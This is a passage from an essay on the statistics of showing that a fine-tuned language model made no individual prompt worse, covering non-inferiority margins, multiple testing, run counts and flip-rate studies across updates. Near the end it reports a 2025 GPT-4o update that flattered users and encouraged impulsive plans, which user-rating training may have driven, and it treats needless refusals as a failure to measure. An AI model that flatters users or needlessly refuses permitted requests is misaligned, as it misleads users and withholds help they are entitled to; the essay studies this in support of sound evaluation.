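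Suppose one prompt fails 2% of the time under both models, while another's failure rate rises from 2% to 2.001% under the new model. The rise has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the result of any given run, so in 1,000 runs it would change no results at least 99% of the time. Any test that clears the first prompt, meaning it concludes the prompt did not get worse, will therefore clear the second almost as often. More runs would eventually expose this rise, but for any number of runs, some smaller rise would be just as hard to detect. So if a test wrongly clears worsened prompts at most 5% of the time, however slight the worsening, it also clears unchanged prompts at most 5% of the time.

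Prompts that clearly improved need fewer runs. If the failure probability fell from 50% to 10%, a few dozen runs on each model are enough to show that it didn't rise. But a fine-tune probably leaves most prompts roughly as they were.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain that only an infinite sample could show exact equality, so researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they will accept. In the resulting study, called a non-inferiority trial, they try to reject the hypothesis that the new drug is worse by the margin or more. To do this, they calculate a confidence interval for the loss and check that its upper end is below the margin. Drug regulators usually allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a drug that is worse by exactly the margin. The examples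 below allow 5%.

For a language model, the margin is the largest rise in a prompt's failure probability that the developer agrees to count as no worsening. The closest medical equivalent is non-inferior safety, which the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes as not raising the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The agency wants researchers to set the margin in advance and justify it by what patients could accept. If no feasible trial can rule out a loss that matters, it wants them to admit this instead of picking a margin they can achieve. By that standard, one margin will rarely suit a whole evaluation set. A one-percentage-point rise may be tolerable if the failure is needlessly refusing a tax question, but if the failure is helping with a weapon, it means 10,000 more harmful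 answers per million requests.

With a margin, a prompt can pass the test even when the data show that it got worse. Suppose a prompt's failure probability rises from 2% to 2.5% and the margin is one point. With about 19,000 runs on each model, a typical 95% confidence interval for the rise would be 0.2 to 0.8 points, which is entirely above zero and below the margin. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016) includes this case among the possible trial results. A developer with this result can say that no prompt got worse by more than a point, but not that no prompt got worse.

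Small losses can also add up over several updates. Schumi and Wittes call this "biocreep". In their example, drug B is slightly worse than drug A and drug C is slightly worse than drug B, but B and C each pass their own trial. With a one-point margin, ten updates could raise a prompt's failure probability from 2% to 12%. To prevent this, the developer can keep an early model and compare every new version with it.

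Careless work makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because random mistakes make the two models look more alike. If the grader misses half of all bad answers, a rise of 1.8 points looks like a rise of 0.9 and may fall within a one-point margin. The ideal drug trial includes a third group on placebo to show whether the trial can detect a difference at all. A developer could similarly include a model known to be worse and check that the evaluation detects the difference.

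The margin has to apply to each prompt. The 2026 paper *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* uses a margin to class updates as improved, worsened or negligible, but applies it to the average effect. An update that broke 100 prompts and repaired 100 others would therefore count as negligible.

### Searching for worsened prompts

A developer might want to find the prompts that got worse, or to show that none did. These tasks need different tests and go wrong in different ways.

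The developer looks for prompts that got worse by testing each one for a rise. If 500 prompts are unchanged and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, up to about 25 of them will seem to have got worse.

The strictest remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm. The simplest way is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of 500 prompts is tested at the 0.01% level. This stricter level makes real harm easier to miss. If a prompt's failure probability rises from 10% to 30%, 100 runs on each model would detect the increase more than 95% of the time at the 5% level, but less than half the time at the 0.01% level.

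A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts. At a rate of 10%, a developer who flags 40 prompts can expect about four false alarms. Goeman and Solari (2011) warn in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* that this guarantee covers only the complete list of flagged prompts. If the developer picks out the eight about household chemicals, the share of false alarms among them may be higher than 10%.

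They propose letting the developer choose any set of prompts after seeing the data, and then calculating how many of them really got worse, at a minimum. The method tests every possible group of prompts for evidence that at least one member got worse. It confirms a group only if that group and every larger group containing it pass this test. The largest unconfirmed group within the chosen set is the greatest number of false alarms the set can contain. Suppose the method confirms prompt 1 on its own, and confirms prompts 2 and 3 as a pair but neither of them alone. The largest unconfirmed group has one member, so at least two of the three prompts got worse, although the developer can't tell whether the second is prompt 2 or prompt 3. These bounds hold for all possible choices at once, a property that *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis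 Testing* (2016) builds on. (There are about 10^150 groups of 500 prompts, so the calculation needs shortcuts.)

However, the method never gives a useful upper limit on the number of prompts that got worse. Goeman and Solari explain that it is designed to reject hypotheses of no effect, and that an exact hypothesis of no effect can never be proved. A search that finds nothing may have used too few runs.

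### Clearing every prompt

To show that no prompt got worse by more than the margin, the developer reverses the hypotheses and assumes that each prompt did get worse by that much unless its own non-inferiority test succeeds. The whole list passes only if every prompt passes. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to Berger (1982).

This procedure needs no correction for the number of prompts. If one prompt did get worse by more than the margin, the list can pass only if that prompt's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other 499 tests cannot make the list more likely to pass. As *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) puts it, there is only a "single" opportunity to wrongly reject the overall hypothesis.

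The true error rate is often well below 5%. If two prompts got worse by exactly the margin and their runs are independent, both pass only 0.25% of the time. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) describes the test as conservative. Some statisticians have suggested relaxing the individual tests to compensate, but the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) rejects this for drug trials because it weakens the evidence on each outcome. Relaxing the tests would also be unsafe here, because if only one prompt got worse and all the others clearly improved, the list passes whenever that one prompt does. A 10% error rate for each prompt would then mean a 10% error rate for the list.

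A harmless fine-tune will usually fail if every prompt has to pass. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) studies this problem at Spotify. Before releasing a change meant to increase music listening, for example, the company might also have to show that it doesn't reduce podcast listening by more than a set margin. If ten such measures are independent and each has an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, all ten pass less than 11% of the time. With 500 independent prompts, each with a 99% chance of passing, all 500 pass only about 0.7% of the time.

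Schultzberg and colleagues prove that it is enough to divide the acceptable chance of any wrongful failure among the tests. For a 90% chance that all 500 unchanged prompts pass, each may fail its test with probability 10% / 500 = 0.02%. Each test therefore needs 99.98% power, which requires more runs.

### Prompts that almost never fail

Prompts that the new model almost always passes need the fewest runs. If the new model's failure probability on a prompt is below 1%, it can't have risen by a full percentage point, whatever the old model's was, so the developer doesn't need to run the old model on that prompt.

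If a prompt fails with probability r, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1%, that chance first drops below 5% at n = 299. A developer who sees no failures in 299 runs can therefore rule out a failure probability of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Doing this for each of 500 prompts takes 149,500 runs without a single failure.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs per prompt | Clean runs for 500 prompts |
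|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 14,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 149,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 15 million |

For small probabilities, each prompt needs about 3 divided by the probability in runs, so a probability ten times smaller requires ten times as many runs.

Even a very good model is unlikely to produce 149,500 clean runs. If every prompt fails once in 10,000 runs on average, far below the 1% limit, the chance of no failures at all is about 1 in 3 million. It is better to plan for a few failures and increase the number of runs accordingly:

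| Failures allowed per prompt | Runs per prompt | Runs for 500 prompts | Chance that all pass if each fails once in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 149,500 | about 1 in 3 million |
| 1 | 473 | 236,500 | 58% |
| 2 | 628 | 314,000 | 98% |

All three rules give the same protection against a prompt that fails 1% of the time. With roughly twice as many runs, an excellent model goes from almost certainly failing the test to almost certainly passing it.

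The developer has to choose the rule before starting. Rerunning a failed prompt until it passes would invalidate the test, because a prompt with a 5% chance of passing each run has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

If all 149,500 runs are clean, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the 500 failure probabilities add up to no more than about 1%, because any larger total would probably have produced at least one failure. This is a much stronger result than each probability being below 1%.

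### Prompts that fail often

Some prompts fail often under both models, such as attacks that succeed about half the time. The developer then has to estimate both failure probabilities. If these are p under the old model and q under the new one, a standard approximation for the number of runs on each model is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (margin − rise)².

The rise is q − p, which is zero for an unchanged prompt. The numbers z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution. For a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a prompt, z₁ is 1.645, and for a 0.02% chance of wrongly failing one, z₂ is 3.540. With p = q = 50% and a margin of ten points,

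n = (1.645 + 3.540)² × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 1,340.

With that many runs, the standard error of the measured rise is about 1.93 points. A prompt is cleared if its measured rise is at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin, or below about 6.8 points. An unchanged prompt exceeds 6.8 points only if its measured rise is 3.54 standard errors above zero by chance, which happens about 0.02% of the time.

| Failure probability under both models | Margin | Runs per prompt on each model | Total for 500 prompts |
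|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 1,340 | 1.3 million |
| 50% | 5 points | 5,380 | 5.4 million |
| 50% | 1 point | 134,000 | 134 million |
| 2% | 1 point | 10,500 | 10.5 million |

The number of runs needed per prompt depends much more on the margin than on the number of prompts. Showing with 90% power that a single prompt got worse by less than a ten-point margin takes about 430 runs on each model. Going from one prompt to 500 only triples the runs needed per prompt, while halving the margin quadruples them.

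A million runs may be a reasonable expense for a large company when the prompts are short texts, but probably not when they are long agent tasks. One pass over 500 software repair tasks cost $715 to $935 in June 2026, so 1,340 passes on each of two models would cost between $1.9 million and $2.5 million.

These figures assume that the fine-tune didn't change any prompt's failure probability. A prompt that improved needs fewer runs. If its failure probability fell from 50% to 40%, about 330 runs on each model are enough. But a prompt that got slightly worse can keep the whole list from passing, even if the rise is within the margin. If its failure probability rose from 50% to 55%, it passes the ten-point test with 1,340 runs only about 83% of the time. Twenty such prompts would all pass about 2% of the time. The developer needs a margin well above the rises that occurred, or many more runs.

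### Why averages need far fewer runs

Published evaluations often use only a few runs per question and still report small differences between models. They can do this because they compare averages.

Wang separates the variance of a model's results into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, so a different set of questions would give a different score. Prediction variance arises because a model's answers to the same question vary. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces data variance, since a hard question tends to lower both scores. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction variance.

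The two methods work best together. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a gap in scores must be about 11 points to be statistically significant with neither method, 8 points with either one alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. At the usual temperature settings, prediction noise tended to be larger than data noise, which makes averaging especially useful. In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from random answers. Averaging over 36 runs would make the two equal and reduce the total error to about a quarter of its original size.

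Since only prediction noise matters for a fixed evaluation set, the standard error of the average change, with N prompts and K runs of each on both models, is

√(Σ [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / K) / N,

where the sum runs over all the prompts. If 500 prompts each fail half the time, ten runs per prompt on each model give a standard error of one percentage point.

The same ten runs give a standard error of 22 points for any single prompt. Errors on different prompts tend to cancel in the average, but this doesn't help support a claim about every prompt. If one prompt's failure probability rose from 50% to 80%, ten runs on each model would fail to reveal the change more often than not, and the average would move by only 0.06 points. Pairing doesn't help with a single prompt either, because it removes differences in difficulty between prompts but not the random variation in each model's runs.

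Comparing averages also requires a margin. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, too large to detect the one-point gap. With enough answers, any consistent gap becomes statistically significant, however small. Wang concludes that researchers also need a separate standard for how large a difference must be to matter.

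### Borrowing evidence from other prompts

Suppose a developer runs the new model ten times on each of 500 prompts and every run is clean. For any one prompt, ten clean runs rule out only failure probabilities of about 26% or more, with 95% confidence. Pooling all 5,000 runs lowers that bound to 0.06%, but only if every prompt has the same failure probability. The data could look the same if 499 prompts never failed and one failed 20% of the time, since that prompt has an 11% chance of passing ten times in a row.

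Hierarchical models are a compromise between these extremes. They let failure probabilities differ but assume that all of them come from a common distribution, which the developer estimates from the whole list. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. If a prompt fails in x of n runs, its estimated failure probability is

(x + a) / (n + a + b).

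The other prompts therefore count like *a* + *b* extra runs, including *a* failures. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) suggests a model of this kind for comparing versions with ten runs per question.

Suppose the results for the whole list suggest a = 1 and b = 99, an average failure probability of 1%. A prompt that fails in three of its ten runs then gets an estimate of 4 / 110, or 3.6%, instead of 30%. For most prompts, moving the estimate towards the average makes it more accurate, because an unusual result is often partly luck. But if this prompt really fails 30% of the time, the estimate is far too low and obscures the kind of failure the developer is looking for.

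The same model is also too reassuring about prompts with clean runs. After ten clean runs, the estimated chance that a prompt fails more than 10% of the time is only about 1 in 100,000. But the estimate was already 3 in 100,000 before the developer ran the prompt, so nearly all of the assurance comes from the assumption that this prompt resembles the others.

That assumption can be reasonable for most prompts and wrong for a few. Wang finds that a beta distribution fits the success probabilities of many evaluation questions well, but no model answers some questions correctly, and Wang suggests treating these separately, with a success probability of exactly zero. A safety fine-tune could likewise leave nearly all prompts alone and make the model refuse one question about poisonous fumes almost every time. The developer can allow for this by adding a second group of badly affected prompts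 to the statistical model. If the data contain no failures, the developer can learn little from them about how large that group is or how often its members fail, so the answer depends heavily on the developer's assumptions.

It helps to pool only prompts that are likely to react in the same way, such as harmless questions that resemble dangerous requests. Pooled estimates can also help the developer choose which prompts to run more often. The developer could run every prompt ten times, then run several hundred new tests on each prompt that had one of the highest estimates or whose failure would do the most damage. The new runs can clear those prompts without any assumption about the others, which would still have only ten runs each.

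## How often do updates make individual prompts worse?

A developer can't estimate from clean runs alone how many badly affected prompts to expect, so results from earlier updates are useful. Several researchers have given the same questions to an old and a new model and counted the answers that went from right to wrong. Most of these counts cover general updates and exam-style questions, and counts for safety training are much harder to find.

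### Right answers that turned wrong

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the negative flip rate for models that label images. They compared two copies of one network that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Both copies labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on about as many.

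Language models behaved similarly. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, replaced a small version of the language model BERT with a larger one and tested how well each could tell whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but the share of answers that went from right to wrong was eight times that. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, training each to choose a sensible ending to a passage. Accuracy barely changed, yet one answer in ten got worse.

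| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Got worse | Got better | Most that the averages allow to get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, trained again | 78.3% | 78.3% | about 5.2% | about 5.2% | 21.7% |
| Small to large BERT | 90.8% | 91.1% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 27.1% |

These rates are shares of all questions, including those the old model got wrong. The last column is calculated from the earlier limits for two pass rates. In each case, the actual number of flips was between about a quarter and two fifths of the maximum. In the running example, where the averages allow up to 100 worsened prompts, the same proportions would mean about 24 to 38.

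That is only a rough guide, because the new models in the table came from separate training runs, whereas a safety fine-tune starts from the old model's weights and may change fewer answers. Retraining causes flips even if the data and design stay the same. When Xie and colleagues retrained the small BERT with new random seeds, accuracy moved by less than a percentage point on four tasks, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of answers went from right to wrong.

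Far more answers count as worse when scores are graded. Echterhoff and colleagues also had the two Llama models summarise conversations and scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference. The average score rose slightly, from 32.1 to 32.3, but 49% of summaries scored lower than before. Many of these drops may be too small for a reader to notice.

Developers can train a model to avoid flips. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, especially on images the old one had labelled correctly. In one experiment this cut flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, at almost the same accuracy. Echterhoff and colleagues used a related method to cut the Llama flips by 41%, to 6.1%. Their method also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, which may account for about half of that reduction, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to flip.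 Xie and colleagues first formulated the goal as training with no flips, but used a softer penalty because the strict condition was too hard to enforce. On average, their penalty removed about a third of the flips.

### Ten runs per question

A single run of each model isn't enough to tell lasting changes from luck. Cacioli therefore ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics ten times on each of four small open models, at a temperature of 0.7. The four models were the before and after versions for two updates.

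Cacioli used a method from psychotherapy research to decide which questions had changed. Psychotherapy researchers use it to check whether a patient's improvement exceeds the measurement error of a questionnaire. Cacioli divided the change in each question's accuracy by an estimated standard error and counted the change as reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
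|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions classed as reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions classed as reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |

The paper's counts for Llama don't agree. The 10.3% corresponds to 206 questions, but one breakdown lists 270 as worse. That breakdown leaves out questions that both models always got right or always got wrong, since those show no detectable change.

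The bigger problem is that "reliably" is too strong a word. For the Llama pair, a change of 16.7 percentage points was enough to count, so a question could qualify with two more wrong answers out of ten. If both models get a question right half the time, the measured difference over ten runs each has a standard error of about 22 points. Such a question would show a gap of at least two answers in either direction about 50% of the time, and would count as reliably worse about 25% of the time, even though nothing had changed.

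The method assumes the same amount of noise for every question, but noise is greatest for questions near 50% and almost absent for questions a model nearly always gets right. The threshold is therefore too low for questions near 50%, where the false alarm rate is about ten times the intended 5%. The main analysis can't be conservative for those questions. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification but considers the analysis conservative, reporting that separate noise estimates by difficulty produced an even larger number of reliable changes.

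Many of the changes are nevertheless too large to be luck. At least half of the 426 Llama questions in the table's two classes changed by at least five answers out of ten. Even if every answer to all 2,000 questions were a coin toss for both models, chance would produce only about 83 changes of that size.

The Qwen results are clearer still. Among the 652 questions that remained after the same exclusions, accuracy rose or fell by an average of 67 points. Average accuracy over all 2,000 questions rose by only 2.8 points, so gains must have added about 12 points to that average and losses must have subtracted about 9.5. Some of these changes are noise, but the Qwen models' answers varied little from run to run.

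Cacioli also shuffled the labels "old" and "new" 1,000 times to see how many declines chance alone would produce. In 95% of shuffles, Qwen appeared to get worse on no more than 299 questions. The real count was 254, so this test found no more declines than chance could explain.

This result probably doesn't show that all the declines could be luck. The figure of 299 is almost exactly what one would get by randomly swapping the old and new accuracy of whole questions. All 560 changed questions would still count as changed, and a coin toss would decide which way each one moved. Like McNemar's test, this shuffle checks only whether the changes lean in one direction. If more questions improve than get worse, the declines make up less than half of the changed questions and can't look unusually high. Testing whether a particular question changed would require shuffling its twenty individual runs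 between the two models.

The same reasoning weakens the result for Llama, where the paper reports that declines exceeded chance. The shuffled figure for Llama was 229, which is consistent with a total of 426 changed questions. That total includes 206 declines, which is fewer than the shuffled figure. Only the conflicting count of 270 declines is higher.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the ten runs with a single answer from each model at temperature zero. The single answers missed 179 of the 425 questions classed as reliably changed, or 42%. They also flagged 329 questions as changed, of which the ten runs did not confirm 83, or 25%. (The abstract gives 25% as the share of unchanged questions that were flagged, but that share is about 5%.) Since the classification produces false alarms, some of the 179 missed changes were probably not real. Others may have been real but invisible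 at temperature zero, because a model's most likely answer to a question can stay the same even if its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

The changes also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 gained in law, economics and psychology, but in physics about two questions improved for every three that got worse. Qwen 3 had more declines than improvements in law but gained in the other three subjects. A developer who compared average scores within each subject could therefore have suspected harm without checking individual questions.

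### Thirty comparisons, none without a flip

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* covers more updates, with one answer per model at temperature zero. It gives flip counts for five updates of small open models on six benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), maths problems (GSM8K and MATH) and programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). It treats a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger.

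Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons. In every one of them, at least ten answers went from right to wrong. The table shows these flips as a share of the questions the old model got right.

| | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
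| GSM8K | 2.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| MATH | 5.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% |
| HumanEval | 12.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 12.9% |

The most extreme figure comes from Mistral on the harder maths problems. The new model failed 248 of the 449 problems the old model had solved, yet overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

Lucky guesses probably explain part of the high rates on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give. A model that guesses again after an update will, on average, lose three quarters of its earlier lucky answers without losing any ability. Guessing is much less likely to explain a flip on a programming task, where the code has to pass a set of tests.

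The counts may also miss some failures. The comparison excludes answers that hit the length limit, because cutting off a good answer could make it look wrong. But a new model that rambles without reaching an answer has become worse for the user.

Predicting which answers will flip would save a developer many runs. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tests several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer or a large difference between the two models' word probabilities. A common score for such signs is the chance that a random flipped question looks riskier than a random unflipped one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 82% to 85% among questions the old model had answered correctly. When it was not known which questions the old model had answered correctly, as is usual for live prompts,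 the score was only 59% to 63%.

In the multiple-choice tests, answers flipped more often on questions where the old model had low confidence, but this pattern was much weaker for maths and programming. Other signs often predicted flips better on programming tasks and harder maths, but none worked best everywhere. A developer therefore can't check only the prompts that were already difficult.

The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of prompts back to the old model. On one maths update, using the new model's confidence to identify risky prompts caught 40% of the flips. On one programming update, this caught none, while using the difference between the two models' word probabilities caught 29%. Only in this last case did overall accuracy clearly improve, by 1.8 points, because going back to the old model also undoes improvements. These signals could help a developer choose which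 prompts to run more often, but they miss too many flips to support a claim that no prompt got worse.

### When a model learns to decline

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) provides the closest prompt-by-prompt evidence on needless refusals, though it is about unanswerable questions, not dangerous ones. Zhang took a small model that reads text and images, already trained on multiple-choice questions about pictures, and trained it further to choose "none of the above" when no option was right or the question didn't fit the picture.

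The test had 5,052 unanswerable questions and 5,626 answerable ones. Zhang compared ordinary fine-tuning with several alternatives, counting how many answers to the answerable questions changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right.

| | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Right answers lost | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 54.6% | – | – |
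| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| Fine-tuning with an added image-matching signal | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Separate veto, strict setting | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Separate veto, looser setting | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised overall accuracy on the two kinds of question from about 72% to 86%, a large improvement that doesn't show the 140 lost answers. Accuracy on the answerable questions alone fell by 1.9 points, which proves that at least 107 of them got worse on this test, but the paired results are needed to count all 140.

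Ordinary fine-tuning was especially likely to undo recently learned answers. The model's earlier training on picture questions had corrected 57 answers, and fine-tuning made 34 of them wrong again, compared with only 106 of the roughly 4,850 other correct answers. If the same is true of safety training, a developer who adds it last should check the abilities that the previous round of training improved.

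The veto in the last two rows avoids most of the damage by leaving the model's weights unchanged. If a separate scoring rule classifies a question as unanswerable, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". This can't make results worse on unanswerable questions, because "none of the above" is always the correct answer to those. It can harm an answerable question only by replacing a correct answer. Zhang set the threshold on separate questions, allowing the veto to replace either no correct answers or correct answers on up to 0.5% of answerable questions. The strict setting replaced no correct answers on the test, but the system declined far fewer unanswerable questions than the model did after ordinary fine-tuning.

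These numbers come from one small model and one training run, and the share of right answers lost also depends on the test. On 912 answerable questions about new diagrams, ordinary fine-tuning corrected five wrong answers and made four right ones wrong. Those four are 0.4% of the questions, compared with 2.5% on the main test.

For harmful requests, the test with look-alike letters described earlier is one of the few prompt-by-prompt comparisons between stages of training. System cards, the reports AI companies publish with new models, mostly give averages, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it needlessly refuses harmless ones. The companies may well have run the old and new models on the same prompts and know how many got worse, but readers can't work that out from the averages.

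### A verdict that changes with the test

Researchers have also studied how ordinary fine-tuning, for tasks such as school maths, affects a model's safety. Their results show how much the outcome of a before-and-after comparison can depend on choices that seem minor, although these studies report average scores and don't cover safety training.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on general instructions that contained nothing about safety. They sent each model 440 unsafe requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. The models complied much more often after fine-tuning, but the size of the increase varied by chance. In the most extreme case, two copies of a Llama model trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds complied with 73% and 82% of requests, a difference of about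 40 requests. A developer who trained the second copy would find many more worsened prompts than one who trained the first. A no-harm claim therefore applies to only one trained model and has to be tested again if the developer repeats the training.

Fraser and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the same instructions, but trained the Llama model on its own answers instead of answers written by people. Safety fell far less. They conclude that most of the damage came from new content rather than from the process of fine-tuning.

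The choice of safety benchmark can reverse the result. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on maths, science and other harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources. After training on school maths, a Llama model gave clearly fewer harmful answers on SORRY-Bench but more on another set of harmful requests. If both shifts are real, the fine-tune probably made answers to some prompts safer and answers to others more harmful. A developer who used only SORRY-Bench would have reported an improvement.

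Graders also disagreed about the direction of change. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used one grader to detect harmful content and another to check whether the model had complied. As training on general instructions continued, a small Llama model's answers became less harmful according to the first grader and more compliant according to the second. Both results may be correct, since a model can respond to a dangerous request with harmless general information.

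In other cases the grader was wrong. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes answered unsafe requests with a single letter or word. The first grader marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, mistaking a loss of ability for a loss of safety. If the old model had given a proper refusal, a developer who counted such an answer as a new harmful one would be right that the prompt got worse but wrong about how.

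### An update that users liked in tests

Favourable A/B tests can miss problems, as they did with a GPT-4o update in 2025. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), this version's offline evaluations generally looked good, and A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive test results, and later called that the wrong decision. It suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem by weakening another signal that had kept flattery in check.

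OpenAI didn't publish a count of prompts that got worse, so we can't tell from this case how common they were. The A/B tests compared how users responded to each version, and a user may well prefer an answer that agrees with them. Running every evaluation prompt on both versions would not necessarily have helped either, because OpenAI's release checks didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy, and a flattering answer doesn't count as a failure if the grading rule doesn't cover flattery.

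## Does a clean result extend to prompts outside the set?

OpenAI's release checks had no evaluation for flattery, and any evaluation set leaves out most of what users will send. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts on both models and establishes that the fine-tuned model does no worse on any of them. What the developer can infer about other prompts depends mostly on how they chose the 1,000.

### At most three in a thousand

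A clean result best supports a claim about prompts outside the set when the set is a random sample from a defined source, such as last month's logs, and the claim is about that source (the superpopulation view). If each model again has one fixed answer to each prompt and the grader makes no mistakes, a clean result on n prompts gives 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of the prompts in the source got worse. The same formula applies to clean runs of a single prompt. For 1,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.3%.

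If the service receives a million prompts a day from the same source, a limit of 0.3% means the fine-tune could make up to about 3,000 of them worse each day, though the real number may be zero. Lowering the limit to one prompt a day would require a clean result on about three million prompts.

No sample can lower the upper limit on the share of prompts that got worse to zero. If one prompt in 100,000 got worse, a random set of 1,000 would still be clean 99% of the time. A larger set could still miss an even smaller share. Showing that the fine-tune never makes a prompt worse would require running every prompt in the source, which is impossible because users haven't written some of them yet.

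Drug researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases of a side effect doesn't show that the drug can't cause it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. Clean results are therefore good evidence only against common failures.

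When models sample their answers at random, one run per model supports an even weaker claim. If the fine-tune raised every prompt's failure probability from zero to 0.1%, every prompt would be worse, yet a single run of 1,000 prompts would still produce no failures 37% of the time.

### Near-copies count for less

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If the new model handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well too, so 1,000 such prompts contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

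1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the size of each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. The quotient is the effective sample size. If the groups are themselves a random sample, a clean result on 1,000 prompts gives these limits:

| Grouping | Correlation within groups | Effective sample size | Upper limit on worsened share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated prompts | – | 1,000 | 0.3% |
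| 100 groups of 10 | 0.1 | 526 | 0.6% |
| 40 groups of 25 | 0.1 | 294 | 1.0% |
| 40 groups of 25 | 1 | 40 | 7.2% |

Kaur calls this a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which describes the grouping directly. That model gives about 0.4% and 0.6% for the two middle rows.

Repeated runs of one prompt also form a group. Five runs on each of 200 prompts make 1,000 results, but the developer has still tested only 200 prompts.

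However, a model can respond differently to near-copies of the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target models. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer went from about one in a million to 19% on the worst rewording. A clean result on one wording therefore doesn't cover the others, so testing several can be worthwhile.

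### Prompts chosen by hand

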